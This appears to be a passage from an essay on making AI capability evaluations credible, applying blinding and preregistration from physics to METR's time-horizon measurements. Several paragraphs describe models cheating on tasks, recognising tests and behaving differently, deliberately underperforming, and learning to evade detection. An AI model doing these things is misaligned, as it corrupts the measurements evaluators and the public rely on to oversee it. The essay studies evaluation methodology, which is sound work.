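Blinding helps people who want the right answer but might unconsciously favour the one they expect. Inside Higher Ed quotes MacCoun and Perlmutter on other motives, conscious or unconscious, such as wanting to refute competitors or to be first. An AI developer also has a commercial interest in a good result, and may know enough about its model to get one without seeing any scores.

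*Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (2020) argues that hiding outcomes is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent bias. Analysts who know roughly how the other variables relate to the outcome can still choose an analysis that favours them, even if they are only mildly self-interested. For example, a developer that knew its model was good at optimisation problems could argue for keeping the five RE-Bench tasks, which lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could therefore also influence the result before the evaluation by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to affect the score.

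The remedy is to give the developer no say in the choices and let an outside evaluator select the tasks, keep them secret and set the rules. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators register their methods, decision criteria, permitted deviations and expected performance before running a test. Even in a blind evaluation, registering the expected performance would let readers check whether later changes had moved the result towards it. None of this helps if the developer can stop publication, so the contract must also ensure that the evaluator can keep its promise to publish.

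An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a galaxy's shape doesn't change when a telescope points at it. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. It also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If a model deliberately underperformed throughout a test, every run would share the error and the null tests could still pass, just as the wrong count of galaxy pairs affected all three versions of the KiDS-450 catalogue.

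Blinding the analysts cannot fix this, because the distortion occurs before there is any result to hide. METR points out that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to evade detection. It says that checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

### Rules that do not fit a new model

Rules based on earlier models can fail when a new model behaves differently, as Sol did by cheating so often. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes physicists' unwritten rule that nothing should change after unblinding unless people would think you stupid for not changing it. Its example is a dark matter search in which every candidate appeared at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of a month. The exception is sensible, but the team has already seen the result when it decides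 which changes are obviously needed.

A strict rule avoids that judgement, but it can also withhold verdicts on claims that a deviation did not affect. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered a plan under which any recorded deviation would make every claim in the study "descriptive only", whether or not the deviation affected that claim. It recorded one deviation and so gave no verdicts for that study.

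It is better to decide in advance when to abandon a single number. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register a study before the model they will use exists. The plan sets a maximum rate of invalid outputs, above which they discard the model and move to the next eligible one.

An evaluator who has to report on a particular model can't replace it with another, but can set a similar limit. For example, the team could agree to publish a range instead of one horizon if reasonable ways of scoring cheating gave horizons that differed by more than a factor of two, which is about the usual uncertainty in METR's estimates. The analysts could apply this rule while blind, because multiplying every horizon by the same secret factor doesn't change their ratios. Sol's horizons differ by a factor of at least 24, so the team would publish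 all three. METR did so without such a rule, but readers had to trust its judgement. DES also had no agreed list of responses when lens bin 2 failed.

The limit would detect only problems that make the scoring rules disagree. A model that deliberately failed some tasks would get nearly the same horizon under every rule.

### Credible measurements and valid predictions

Even with perfect blinding, a measured horizon describes only a model's performance on the tasks in the suite. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance on a particular dataset and learning problem, and that broader claims need additional assumptions. Blinding can make it more credible that a model's horizon on METR's tasks is 11.3 hours, but not that the model could do 11 hours of someone's job.

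The secret factor works because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how well the curve fits, but this also hides a real source of error. If the people METR pays take twice as long as the workers a reader has in mind, every horizon is twice as long as it should be for that reader, and the curve fits just as well. In gravitational lensing, a uniform sheet of mass causes the same kind of problem for the Hubble constant.

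The error could be large. For METR's original paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), contractors and regular maintainers fixed the same kinds of issue in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. With a doubling every four months, a factor of 5 equals about nine months of progress and a factor of 18 about 17 months.

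METR's suite has no task over 30 hours, so predictions for longer tasks also assume that the relation between human time and difficulty continues beyond the tested range. Fithian sees no reason in principle why it should. Difficulty could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply.

The original paper used the trend to estimate that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval excluded changes in the trend and differences between the tests and real work, which the paper considered the main sources of uncertainty. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and doubling every four months, the same calculation now gives about May 2027. That is about two years earlier, though the original measurements may have been sound.

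An evaluator could test such a prediction by registering it before building the longer tasks. The curve fitted to Opus 4.6 implies a success rate of about 22% on 100-hour tasks. If the evaluator built twenty of them and gave the model one attempt at each, the curve would predict four or five successes, and ten would be about 3 standard deviations too many. Timing one person on each task would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work, and several people might have to try a task that long before one succeeded. Blind scoring would keep the evaluator's hopes for the forecast from affecting the result. A failed forecast would be more informative than any further analysis of the existing 228 tasks.
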